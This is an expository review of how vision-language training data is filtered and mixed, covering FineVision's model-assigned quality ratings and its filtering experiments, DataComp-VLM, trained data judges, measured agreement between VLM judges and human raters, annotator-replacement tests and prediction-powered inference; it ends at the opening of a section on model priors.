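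The source datasets came in many formats, so Anthropic's Claude analysed each one and wrote a script to turn its annotations into questions and answers. For example, an annotation that places a cat to the left of a dog becomes a yes-or-no question. People reviewed every script and a random sample of the output to check that the questions and answers matched the original annotations. This check would not reveal errors already in the annotations.

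Charts and tables supply about 39% of the turns in FineVision, because many questions can be asked about one chart. PlotQA, a set of questions about plots, has 20.2 million turns on only 157,000 images.

The full FineVision collection works well as training data. Wiedmann and colleagues trained the same small VLM on FineVision and on three earlier open collections. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, FineVision led Cambrian-7M by 5.1 percentage points, The Cauldron by 12.7 and LLaVA-OneVision by 14.3. Leaked test images don't explain the lead, since about 1% of FineVision's images closely resembled benchmark images, compared with 2–3% for the other collections, and removing these images lowered FineVision's score less than theirs.

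### Four ratings for every turn

Two open Qwen models rated the turns. Qwen3-32B accepts only text and handled the text-only ratings, while Qwen2.5-VL-32B handled those that required the image. Each prompt described five grades and asked for a single number:

- *Formatting*: whether the text is clean and readable.
- *Relevance*: whether the answer responds to the question.
- *Visual dependency*: whether the question needs an image at all.
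- *Image correspondence*: whether this image contains what the question needs.

The release post, Hugging Face's *FineVision* (2025), gives the share of turns that received each score. The paper's figures differ slightly.

| Rating | What the prompt asks about | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | Question and answer | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 77.5% | 20.3% |
| Relevance | Question and answer | 2.9% | 0.5% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 65.4% |
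| Visual dependency | Question | 11.0% | 20.4% | 2.6% | 24.2% | 41.8% |
| Image correspondence | Image and question | 8.1% | 3.6% | 17.3% | 26.8% | 44.1% |

A dataset on Hugging Face with the same four rating fields includes a turn that asks what a man in a green sweater is doing, and why the model thinks so. The answer is "photographing. The man is snapping a photo." The turn is rated 5 for relevance and visual dependency, 4 for formatting and 3 for image correspondence. On FineVision's scale, a 3 for image correspondence means the image contains some of the relevant information. A filter that required at least 4 on every rating would remove this turn because of that one score, although the question and answer look usable.

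None of the four prompts has the judge check whether the answer is true of the image. The relevance prompt mentions accuracy, but a judge without the image can't check it. Suppose a photograph shows two hens, the question is "How many hens are there?" and the answer is "There are three hens." The text is clean, the answer addresses the question, the question needs an image, and the image shows hens. This turn could get a 5 on all four ratings, and training on it could lead the new model to miscount.

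### Models rating model-written text

Models also wrote many of the answers. At least 30 of the 185 subsets contain model-written text, judging by their names, the titles of their source papers and the descriptions by Wiedmann and colleagues. They include captions by GPT-4V and GPT-4o, ten sets of synthetic charts, documents and diagrams, and page transcriptions by a VLM. Together these subsets hold about 8.2 million samples, a third of the total, but only about 14% of the turns. More than half of those samples come from OpenOrca, a text-only set of GPT answers. The true number of such subsets is probably higher, because a name often doesn't reveal whether a model wrote the answers.

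Many of these names refer to OpenAI's models, so the Qwen judges were mostly not rating their own output. But the formatting and relevance ratings favour fluent, complete answers, which language models write easily whether or not the content is correct. A caption with an invented street address, like the one BLIP2 wrote for a house with a pool, would not score lower on either rating because of the invention.

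### The filtering experiment

To test the ratings, Hugging Face trained a 460-million-parameter VLM for 20,000 steps on differently filtered versions of FineVision. Each run took about 20 hours on 32 H100 chips. The 11 benchmarks cover charts, documents, diagrams, science questions and general questions about pictures.

One series of filters removed turns that scored below a threshold on a single rating. Another kept only turns that reached the threshold on all four ratings. In both series, the full dataset gave the best average result, and results worsened as the threshold rose. For visual dependency and image correspondence, the models ranked exactly in order of threshold, from 1 (keep everything) as the best to 5 as the worst.

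The team then tried filtering only late in training. They started with a model trained on all the data for 20,000 steps and trained it for another 20,000, with or without a filter. The unfiltered data again did best.

Hugging Face compared the models mainly by average rank across the benchmarks, which shows the order of the models but not how far apart they were. The conclusions in the paper's appendix are also more cautious than those in the release post. Wiedmann and colleagues write there that filtering "generally" brought no improvement, and conclude only that these particular ratings make poor filters.

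### Lost variety, curated data or weak judges

One of the release post's three explanations is that removing turns hurts more than keeping a few bad ones, at least with a large dataset and long training. Two other results from the same project support this. When the team removed the subsets in other languages, mainly Chinese, the model did slightly worse, even though its language model had learned only English. Among the earlier collections, LLaVA-OneVision has more than twice as many samples as The Cauldron but less varied images, and it produced the weaker model. This second result is weak evidence because there were only four collections to compare.

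One of the team's measures of variety is the *participation ratio*. Each image becomes a vector, and the measure describes how evenly the vectors spread over the possible directions:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one has 97% of the variance and the others have 1% each, the ratio is about 1.06. The ratio is 183 for FineVision, 153 for Cambrian-7M, 129 for The Cauldron and 87 for LLaVA-OneVision. The team didn't report it for the filtered versions, though that would have directly tested how much variety the filters removed.

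Repetition is part of the same explanation. One pass over FineVision takes about 12,000 steps, so the unfiltered model went through the data about 1.7 times. Only 20.3% of turns are rated 5 for formatting, and a model trained on just those would see each about eight times, if they are of average length. If the four ratings were independent, about 2.4% of turns would have a 5 on all of them, and the model would see each nearly 70 times, though this estimate is rough because the ratings are correlated. The experiment therefore compared data that differed in repetition as well as quality. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that strict CLIP filtering also did badly when the model had to repeat a small set many times. The languages test fits this pattern too, as the benefit of keeping other languages appeared only after the first full pass.

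The second explanation is that FineVision had little bad data to remove. Its sources are datasets that researchers had already prepared for training, not raw web pages. The ratings for formatting and relevance are consistent with this, since fewer than 4% of turns scored 1 or 2 on either. But a wrong answer about an image can still score well on both, so FineVision may contain many such errors.

The third explanation is that the judges weren't good enough. Hugging Face had to balance quality against cost, because four ratings for each of 89 million turns means up to 356 million judgements. The team reports no comparison with human ratings, which would have tested this explanation. Captioning tasks tended to score low on image correspondence, which suggests a fault in either the judges or the prompts. The typical captioning question is "Describe this image", and any intact image contains everything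 needed to answer it, so such turns should get a 5 by the wording of the scale.

A better judge with the same prompts would still overlook the miscounted hens. The ratings also seem to measure the type of task as much as the quality of the example. Mathematics scored lower than other subjects on all four ratings. Chart questions scored high on image correspondence and low on visual dependency, and these two ratings moved in opposite directions across the dataset. A threshold on visual dependency therefore removes many chart questions, a threshold on image correspondence removes many captions, and applying both leaves an odd mix of tasks. Several of the 11 benchmarks test charts and documents, so a model trained on fewer examples of these will score lower even if every remaining turn is excellent.

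This fourth explanation is easy to test. A filter could remove the lowest-rated tenth of each category instead of applying one threshold to the whole dataset. The mixture of tasks would then stay the same, so any change in the results would come from the turns themselves. Hugging Face has published the scores for every turn, so other teams can try this.

### Choosing the mixture instead

*DataComp-VLM* (Farina, Udandarao and colleagues, June 2026), a much larger project, also points to the importance of the data mixture. It applies the idea of the DataComp contest to generative VLMs. The team collected 160 datasets with 6 trillion tokens of text and images. Participants choose how to filter, mix, format and sample this data, then train models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 6.25 to 200 billion tokens. The models are tested on up to 52 benchmarks.

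Farina and colleagues found that the mixture of data mattered more than filtering for the quality of a training set. Mixtures with many instruction examples (questions or requests about an image, with answers) improved more with scale than mixtures with many captions. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on their dataset, DCVLM-Baseline, for 200 billion tokens scored 63.6% on 33 core tasks, 5.4 points more than with FineVision.

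For a smaller model with 2 billion parameters and 25 billion training tokens, the team's model card on Hugging Face, *dcvlm-2b-model*, gives the mixture as 70% visual instructions, 15% text, 10% captions and 5% documents that combine text and images. It compares this model with one of the same design that trained on FineVision for the same number of tokens:

| Type of task | FineVision | DCVLM-Baseline |
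|---|---|---|
| General understanding | 55.3 | 62.3 |
| Knowledge | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Reading text and charts | 51.9 | 45.8 |
| Detailed visual tasks | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| Several languages | 40.6 | 44.2 |
| Text only | 46.3 | 47.8 |
| Average over 33 tasks | 50.6 | 51.7 |

The average lead is only 1.1 points, but the differences on individual tasks are large and go in both directions. FineVision is well ahead on reading text and charts, which fits its large share of charts and documents. A developer who wants a model to read invoices would get a better one from FineVision, despite its lower average.

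The comparison with FineVision can't show by itself that mixing beats filtering, because the two datasets also have different sources. That conclusion depends on Farina and colleagues' wider experiments, which cover models up to 17 times larger than Hugging Face's. This makes it less likely that filtering failed on FineVision only because the model was small. Repetition is also a less obvious cause here, since even the longest runs use only about 3% as many tokens as the corpus contains, though a small dataset with a large share of the mixture could still repeat often.

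*DecoupleMix* (2026) criticises open projects for relying too much on quality filters and paying too little attention to how difficult and varied the data is. Its method scores whole datasets instead of single examples, searches for good proportions with a small model, and reuses those proportions for larger models. This leaves a few hundred decisions instead of tens of millions, which makes them easier to test by training. However, a single proportion for a whole dataset can't separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

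### Judges with special training

Evidence that model judges improve training data comes mostly from web data. In *Finetuned Multimodal Language Models Are High-Quality Image-Text Data Filters*, Wang, Mrini and colleagues (2024) proposed a generative judge to replace the CLIP score. Hugging Face did not fine-tune its judges, but Wang and colleagues built a set of instruction examples and used it to teach a multimodal model to score image-text pairs. Their judge, MLM-Filter, rates each pair on four complementary measures, which can separate faults that a CLIP score combines into one number. They report that it outperformed the usual filters, including the CLIP score.

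*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) introduced UniFilter, a judge trained, as the title suggests, on artificial examples. This avoids the cost of human ratings, since a developer who deliberately makes a poor example already knows it is poor. But like the box verifier by Zhang and colleagues, the judge may miss faults that nobody thought to include in the examples.

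The UniFilter team compared their filter with two strong competitors, MLM-Filter and the CLIP-type filter by Fang, Jose and colleagues, which had selected better data than DataComp's own filters. For each filter, they trained a VLM on the captions it selected and tested the model on five sets of questions about images, without worked examples. The model trained on UniFilter's selection did best on all five.

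A second experiment used web documents in which text and images alternate. Each test prompt included four or eight worked examples before the question, to measure how well the model learns from them. Compared with the earlier filters, UniFilter's selection raised the average score by 0.7 points with four examples and by 2.8 with eight. The first gain is small, but the second is large enough to matter to a developer choosing a filter.

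Developers have also fine-tuned compact VLMs, including a small Qwen2-VL, as judges. Scoring with a compact model takes less compute, which matters when a dataset has tens of millions of examples. But a compact judge trained on a larger model's ratings also learns that model's mistakes.

### When filtering helps

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different baselines. Wang and colleagues compared their judge with the CLIP score, and UniFilter's reported gains are over other filters, whereas Hugging Face compared its filters with no filtering at all. UniFilter could be the best filter for web captions and still give worse results on FineVision than no filtering.

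The starting data matters at least as much. Suppose a judge removes 80% of the bad examples in a dataset but also 20% of the good ones. Among 1,000 web pairs of which 600 are bad, it removes 480 bad pairs and 80 good ones, and the share of bad pairs falls from 60% to 27%. Among 1,000 curated examples of which 30 are bad, it removes 24 bad examples and 194 good ones, and the share falls from 3% to under 1%. The judge discards one good example for every six bad ones in the web data, but eight good examples for every bad one in the curated data. LAION's filter discarded about 90% of its web pairs and still left a useful dataset, but a filter that strict would probably ruin a dataset like FineVision.

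The result also depends on what the developer holds constant. Hugging Face fixed the number of training steps, so filtering out some turns meant repeating the rest more often. If a developer can train on only one million of FineVision's samples, choosing the best million adds no repetition, and even a mediocre rating might help. *CLIVO* (2026), a method for choosing mixtures of instruction data, also assumes a fixed amount of training data. It cites earlier work in which carefully selected subsets matched the full dataset and beat it on some benchmarks, and other work in which wrong answers and invented content made models worse. Neither finding contradicts Hugging Face's, since none of the company's four ratings checks for wrong answers.

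Wiedmann and colleagues make a similar point about how developers build filters. Their appendix lists methods with reported gains that select for something more specific than general quality. For instance, Self-Filter keeps the most difficult instructions, and XMAS selects examples partly by whether the image and text agree. Developers could also use FineVision's ratings to choose which examples to count twice, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues did with CLIP scores, without discarding any data.

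*Gestalt* (2026) describes a model that compresses each image into a limited set of visual tokens, which can lose small details. For example, the number on a distant bus may be readable in the photograph but not in the compressed version, so training on a question about it would teach the model to guess. The developers therefore had Qwen3-VL-32B check that the evidence for each answer was still visible after compression. This check is specific to the model they were training, so an example they removed might be perfectly good for another model. They also used Qwen3-VL-32B to remove mismatched pairs from their earlier training data.

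The choice of benchmarks can also change whether a filter appears to help or hurt. UniFilter's gains are on questions about images, while Hugging Face's 11 benchmarks put much more weight on reading charts and documents. Transcription tasks, which have no real question and often produce untidy text, scored below other tasks on formatting and relevance. Filtering on those ratings may therefore lower scores more on reading tests than on questions about photographs. Wiedmann and colleagues also cite Pouget and colleagues, who found that keeping only English pairs in web data improved scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries but reduced the model's knowledge of other cultures and its accuracy for poorer groups.

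## How far model judges agree with human raters

Hugging Face reported no comparison between its judges' ratings and people's, so its filters may have failed because the judges were weak. Since 2024, other researchers have compared many VLM judges with human raters. The judges match people closely on some visual tasks and barely at all on others, and agreement usually depends more on the task than on the model.

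### Scoring, comparing and ranking in 2024

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, made the first large comparison. They collected 4,414 images with instructions from 14 datasets, including photographs, charts, mathematics problems, website screenshots and AI-made pictures. Six VLMs wrote about 17,000 answers. Eleven VLMs then judged answers in three ways, and six members of the team did the same work independently:

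- *Scoring*: the judge gives an answer 1 to 5 points. The team measured the correlation with people's scores.
- *Pair comparison*: the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. The measure is the share of choices that match people's.
- *Ranking*: the judge puts several answers in order. The team counted the changes needed to turn the judge's order into the human one and divided by the number of answers. A perfect match gives 0, and swapping two neighbours in a list of four gives 0.5.

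| Judge | Scoring | Pairs, with ties | Pairs, without ties | Ranking (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.490 | 63.6% | 77.3% | 0.361 |
| Gemini | 0.304 | 50.9% | 61.5% | 0.432 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 0.184 | 46.0% | 64.8% | 0.501 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.170 | 43.8% | 64.4% | 0.486 |

On pairs without ties, a coin toss would agree with people half the time, so most of these judges were only somewhat better than chance. Scoring went badly partly because Gemini and several other judges gave most answers about 4 points, which hardly separates good answers from bad ones, whereas comparing a pair forces the judge to choose between them.

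Agreement also varied by subject. GPT-4V matched people on 92% of the pairs about AI-made pictures but on only 65% of those about science questions. Over six repeats of each item, it gave the same response more than half the time for only 61% of scores, 68% of pairs and 42% of rankings. Its scores also rose by 0.6 points on average when the team lengthened the answers without changing their meaning.

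The team also tried a looser test, in which human raters saw GPT-4V's decision and said whether they agreed. The raters accepted 70% of its scores and 79% of its pairwise choices. The test is looser because someone who would have given an answer 3 points may still accept a 4.

High agreement with human raters doesn't prove that a judge used the image. On a smaller sample of pairs without ties, GPT-4V matched people 87% of the time even when it received no image.

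All of these models are now obsolete, but researchers still test new judges on the same three tasks, for example in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

### Single items and averages

Recent model judges agree fairly well with human raters on narrow questions. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests image generators that combine several reference pictures, and it breaks each judgement into yes-or-no checks. Five people answered 5,924 of these checks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Doubao 1.8 each agreed with the majority on about 85% of them, and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B agreed on 80%.

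Agreement is harder to reach on broader categories. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026), Claude Opus 5 sorted AI-made images into four outcomes. When it chose an outcome directly, its kappa with the human labels was only 0.46. Splitting the choice into a series of simpler questions raised kappa to 0.61, and revising those questions raised it to 0.68, so the way a developer asks can matter a great deal. But a better prompt can't settle what a category means, and two people reached a kappa of only 0.52 on whether an image belonged to the vaguest one.

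Averaging scores also makes agreement look much better. *StudioBench* (2026), which tests AI systems that make films, compared a model judge with three human raters on 116 tasks. The judge's average score for each system across all tasks correlated almost perfectly with the raters' average (0.997). Among films made for the same task, the correlation was 0.656, and the judge ranked 72% of film pairs in the same order as the raters, excluding ties. The 0.997 correlation is partly due to tasks for which a system delivered no film, which the judge and the raters both scored as zero.

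This judge is good enough to rank film-making systems, but a developer who used it to keep the better film of each pair as training data would, by the raters' standard, keep the worse one more than a quarter of the time. Filters and verifiers judge single items, so their developers need the lower figure, for agreement on individual pairs.

Two model judges can agree closely with each other and still disagree with people, so their scores need to be checked against human ratings. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026) used Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 to judge work that AI agents had produced for office tasks. On 24 text outputs, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with people's. On 24 visual outputs, the correlation was −0.26. With so few examples, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.2, but even 0.2 would be weak agreement. Yet on 1,428 visual cases, Sonnet's scores had a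 rank correlation of 0.87 with GPT-5.4's.

### Rare objects, specialist images and languages

In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-VL list the objects in photographs from two human-labelled datasets. They estimated that its labels cost as little as a thousandth of what human labels would and reached 50–80% of their quality. The model labelled people, cars and guitars well but did poorly on uncommon or ambiguous classes such as "mask", "tape" and "marker".

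Models trained on these labels still reached about 90% of the performance of models trained on human labels. One likely reason is that random errors partly average out in training. Another is that the human labels contained many mistakes, especially in Objects365, the dataset with more unusual classes. For some Objects365 classes, the model-made labels produced the better classifier, so low agreement can result from errors in the human labels.

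Qwen3-VL's errors depended on how the question was asked. Given a list of all the classes in COCO, the 8-billion-parameter version found 94% of the labelled objects, but only 68% of its labels were correct. When asked a separate yes-or-no question about each class, it found 90%, and 77% of its labels were correct. Xie and colleagues combined the two methods, using the list to propose labels and yes-or-no questions with clarified class names to check them. The model then found 87% of the objects, and 85% of its labels were correct. A classifier trained on these labels reached an average precision of 82.7%, compared with 83.3% for one trained on human labels. COCO consists mainly of common objects, though, and Qwen3-VL may well have been trained on it.

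The gap between models and people is wider on specialist images. In SenseBench, Zhong and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions about faults in satellite and aerial images. People answered 90% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.4 62%. On images with several faults, people stayed at 90%, while both models fell to about 41%. Testing a judge only on images with one fault would therefore give a much too high estimate of its accuracy. GPT-5.4 did better, at 76%, on questions that involved comparing two images, which fits the 2024 finding that comparison is easier than scoring.

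Language greatly affects the accuracy of some judges but barely affects others. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLM judges in 25 languages. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to choose the answer that the reference labels preferred. GPT-5 matched the labels 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 62.0%, and most of the other judges also did worst in Kazakh.

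Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers, so bad translations could explain part of the drop. When the team used weaker translation models, Qwen3-VL-32B's average across all languages fell from 68.8% to 64.4% and then 58.1%. The ranking of the judges stayed the same, as the team points out, but this doesn't show that the gap between languages is real. GPT-5's steady accuracy is better evidence that it is, because GPT-5 could hardly have done so well if the Kazakh versions had lost the information needed to choose.

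Accuracy varied more by type of task than by language. GPT-5 was right on 88% of pairs about mathematics and 84% of those testing for invented content, but on only 61% of general requests. Qwen3-VL-32B got 50% on general requests, no better than guessing. These pairs come from VL-RewardBench, which targets cases that are difficult even for the best models (*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, 2026), so accuracy on ordinary data may be higher.

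Average accuracy can also hide a judge's sensitivity to the order of the answers. Laskar and colleagues presented every pair in both orders. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL had nearly the same average accuracy, 61.9% and 62.2%. But reversing the order changed the smaller model's accuracy by 36 percentage points and the larger one's by only 2.5. Data filtering that relies on pair comparisons should therefore include both orders of each pair.

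Research on text-only labelling has had similar results. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) tested 17 language models on hate speech in Bangla and found that small changes to the prompt could change the labels. Larger models weren't reliably better. Most of the models are at least a generation old, so their low scores are weak evidence about current models, but the test is easy to repeat.

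### How human disagreement limits a judge's score

Unreliable human labels lower even a perfect judge's measured agreement. Suppose two people each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, and the correct answer is "yes" for half the questions. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time and gives a kappa of 0.64. A model that was always right would agree with either person 90% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80.

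A judge that was always right on this task would agree with people 90% of the time. If people were instead right 99% of the time, a judge with 90% agreement would be right only about 91% of the time, and replacing people with it would produce about nine times as many errors. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the report also gives the accuracy of the people.

Researchers often treat agreement between people as an upper limit. *On the Cultural Anachronism and Temporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) does so for its automatic scoring of answers. Two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, and the scoring program agreed with them at 0.85 and 0.84. Human agreement is a useful benchmark, but the example above shows that it isn't a strict limit. A model can exceed it by making fewer random errors than people do or by copying errors that people share, and the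 agreement figure doesn't distinguish the two cases.

*StudioBench* compares its judge's correlation with human raters (0.656) to the correlation between one rater and the others (0.692). But it measured the judge against the average of three raters, and each rater against the average of only two. An average of three is steadier, so the comparison slightly favours the judge.

A model that agrees with people on several tasks may still disagree with them on another. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, a VLM labelled altered pictures using the same instructions as human annotators. In four of five experiments, it agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. In the fifth, it identified a clear baseball bat in 53 of 114 pictures where annotators saw only a stick-like object. That experiment measured how often a bat kept its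 shape but was no longer recognisable as a bat. The rate was 87.5% by the annotators' labels and 37.5% by the model's.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison with people into a yes-or-no decision about replacing them. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 examples. For labels that fall into categories, it works like this:

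1. The people and the model all label the same randomly chosen examples.
2. The researcher sets one person aside, say Anna. On each example, the model's score is the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model. Anna's score is the share who gave the same label as Anna.
3. The model gets a point if its score is at least as high as Anna's, and Anna gets a point if hers is at least as high as the model's. Both get one if they are equal. Averaging over the examples gives the model's advantage rate, ρ_model, and Anna's, ρ_Anna.
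4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_model > ρ_Anna − ε. The margin ε allows the model to be slightly worse because it is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects the results for having run several tests.
6. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

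Suppose there are 100 images. The model and Anna score equally on 80, the model scores higher on 8, and Anna scores higher on 12. Then ρ_model is 0.88 and ρ_Anna is 0.92. For each image, let d be Anna's point minus the model's, so that d averages 0.04 and has a standard deviation s of about 0.448. The test statistic is

t = (average d − ε) / (s / √n)

With the crowd-worker margin of 0.1, t is (0.04 − 0.1) / 0.0448 = −1.34. If the model were worse by the full margin, the chance of a result at least this favourable would be about 9%. That is above the usual 5% limit, so the model doesn't beat Anna. With the expert margin of 0.2, t is −3.57 and the chance is about 0.03%, so the model does beat her.

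The same labels can therefore pass or fail depending on how much the researcher thinks Anna's time is worth. This is reasonable for a budget decision, but passing with a wide margin doesn't mean the model is as accurate as an expert. A developer of medical training data might prefer a margin of zero.

Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, mostly of text. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. In one of the two image datasets, six skilled annotators had scored features of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat all six annotators, GPT-4o beat none, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini beat four. All the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry. A developer could reasonably use a model to label colour and people to label the rest.

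### Panels without shared annotators

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label every example, but in crowdsourcing each worker may label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of examples and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if the mixed labels agree with each other nearly as well as the human labels do. The test measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works for any number of labellers.

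The permitted loss depends on how much people disagree. If R is the human panel's agreement, the mixed panel may lose up to

ε = 0.1 × (1 − R)

This makes the test strict when human raters agree closely. In Flickr8k-Expert, experts rated how well captions matched photographs, and their agreement was 0.87, so the permitted loss was 0.013. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reduced agreement to 0.85 and failed, as did every other model. Caption filters make the same kind of judgement, so this result is a reason to doubt that a current VLM can replace expert reviewers there.

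Across 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, sound and video, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 35%. The pass rate rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each model. Some of the extra passes may be luck, since more attempts give a model more chances to pass. In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model's label increased the panel's agreement, which confirms that agreement between people isn't a strict upper limit for models.

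The image dataset CIFAR-10H has both human labels and known correct answers. The average person labelled 94% of its small photographs correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works for simple object classes.

Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. Human agreement was only 0.12 for choices between AI-made pictures and 0.04 for AI-made videos. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

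Both tests compare the model only with the people who took part, so they can't detect a mistake that the model shares with those people. A model can also pass overall while disagreeing with a minority. On a text dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against all the annotators, but three of them failed against Latinx annotators alone.

### Correcting a model's count with a small audit

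Developers sometimes need a reliable total more than a decision about each image. Suppose a model flags 8% of 100,000 images as defective. In a random audit of 500 images, people flag 55 and the model flags 40, including 30 that people also flag. The model and the people agree on 465 images, or 93%, with a kappa of 0.59, but the model flags over a quarter fewer images than people do.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a way to combine the two sources. It makes no assumptions about how the model works or how accurate it is. For a simple rate, the estimate is

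p = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f is the model's label and y is the human label, each 1 for defective and 0 for fine. The first sum runs over all N = 100,000 images and the second over the n = 500 audited ones. *PERRY* (2025), which adapts the idea to another problem, explains that the first term uses the large unlabelled set, while the second corrects the model's bias. In the example, the first term is 0.08 and the second is (55 − 40)/500 = 0.03, so the corrected rate is 11%.

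The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the second term. People flagged 25 images that the model missed, and the model flagged 10 that people didn't. The difference y − f is therefore 1 for 25 images, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 465. Its variance is 35/500 − 0.03² = 0.0691. The variance of the model's labels is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, so the standard error is

√(0.0736/100,000 + 0.0691/500) = 0.0118

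Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 2.3 percentage points on either side.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 8.0% | 7.8–8.2% |
| Audit alone | 11.0% | 8.3–13.7% |
| Audit and model combined | 11.0% | 8.7–13.3% |

The estimate from the model's labels alone has the narrowest interval but is wrong, because having 100,000 labels removes chance variation without correcting the model's tendency to miss defects. The last two estimates are equal only because the model happened to flag 8% of both the audit and the full set. If it had flagged 9% of the full set, the combined estimate would have been 12%.

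Using the model narrows the interval by about a sixth. An audit without the model would need about 700 images to get an interval this narrow, so the model's labels save about 200 human labels. The saving depends on how often the model and people disagree. If all 40 of the model's flags had matched human flags, the interval would have been 9.5–12.5%.

Poor labels can make the combined interval wider than the audit's own. If only 10 of the model's 40 flags had matched, the interval would have been 7.6–14.4%. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight in both terms of the formula and moving that weight towards zero when the labels are unhelpful. In the original example, the best weight is about 0.69, which narrows the interval slightly to 8.8–13.2%.

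The method corrects the total but not the individual labels. Going by the audit, the model missed defects in about 5,000 of the 100,000 images and wrongly flagged about 2,000, and another model trained on those labels would still learn from the errors. An overall correction can also hide the fact that the model always gets a particular class wrong, such as the scooters labelled as bicycles, so a developer who cares about rare classes has to audit enough examples of each.

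### Whether human reference labels are still human

Comparisons between model judges and human raters assume that the human labels came from people. In 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of crowd workers paid to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model to do it. The figure may not apply to other tasks, because they studied only a few dozen workers and chatbots make summarising especially easy.

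Three years later, 404 Media reported that contractors training OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). Two of the three contractors interviewed about OpenAI's projects described such dismissals, and one said many people in a group of thousands had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of them, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

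The article gives no overall rate, and we couldn't tell from the number of dismissals how many people escaped notice. Reviewers had internal instructions not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable, so they had to rely on signs such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work.

The crowd workers wrote summaries, and the contractors rated and criticised chatbot answers, so neither report measured how often image annotators use models. A copied image label might be harder to notice than copied text, because a "yes" or a "no" has no writing style. Deitke and colleagues' spoken descriptions were one safeguard, but they suit captions better than quick classifications.

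If annotators copied labels from the model being tested as a judge, its measured agreement with humans would be too high. Suppose the judge agrees with 80% of the labels that humans chose themselves, but annotators secretly copied a fifth of the reference labels from the same model. If the copied labels always match the judge's, measured agreement rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84%. Agreement between annotators would also rise if several of them used that model, so checking it wouldn't reveal the copying.

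Careless work causes a different error. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. In an alternative annotator test with three people, a model has to beat two of them, and someone who answers at random is easy to beat. Random answers also make the comparison with the other two people less precise, so a developer could reject a good judge or accept a poor one.

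## Labels that follow expectation instead of the image

A model can agree with people about ordinary photographs while making little use of the images. Nearly every dog has four legs, so a labeller that always answers "four" will match the human label on nearly every dog. The *model prior* is what a model expects before it processes a particular image. A strong prior helps when a photograph is blurred or a leg is out of view, but it also produces wrong labels for the rarest images in a dataset, such as a photograph of a dog that has lost a leg.

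### How Vo and colleagues altered familiar images

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested this by changing one countable detail in pictures of familiar things. They made the animal pictures in three steps:

1. OpenAI's o4-mini listed 100 well-known animals.
2. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated a side view of each one.
3. Gemini added one leg to each picture, and people kept only those that clearly showed a three-legged bird or a five-legged mammal.

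This left 91 animals. The team also used image generators to alter car and shoe logos, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to change a star or stripe on a flag, a piece on a chessboard, or a row or column of a game board. One more set contained optical illusions altered so that the textbook answer was wrong, and another contained grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

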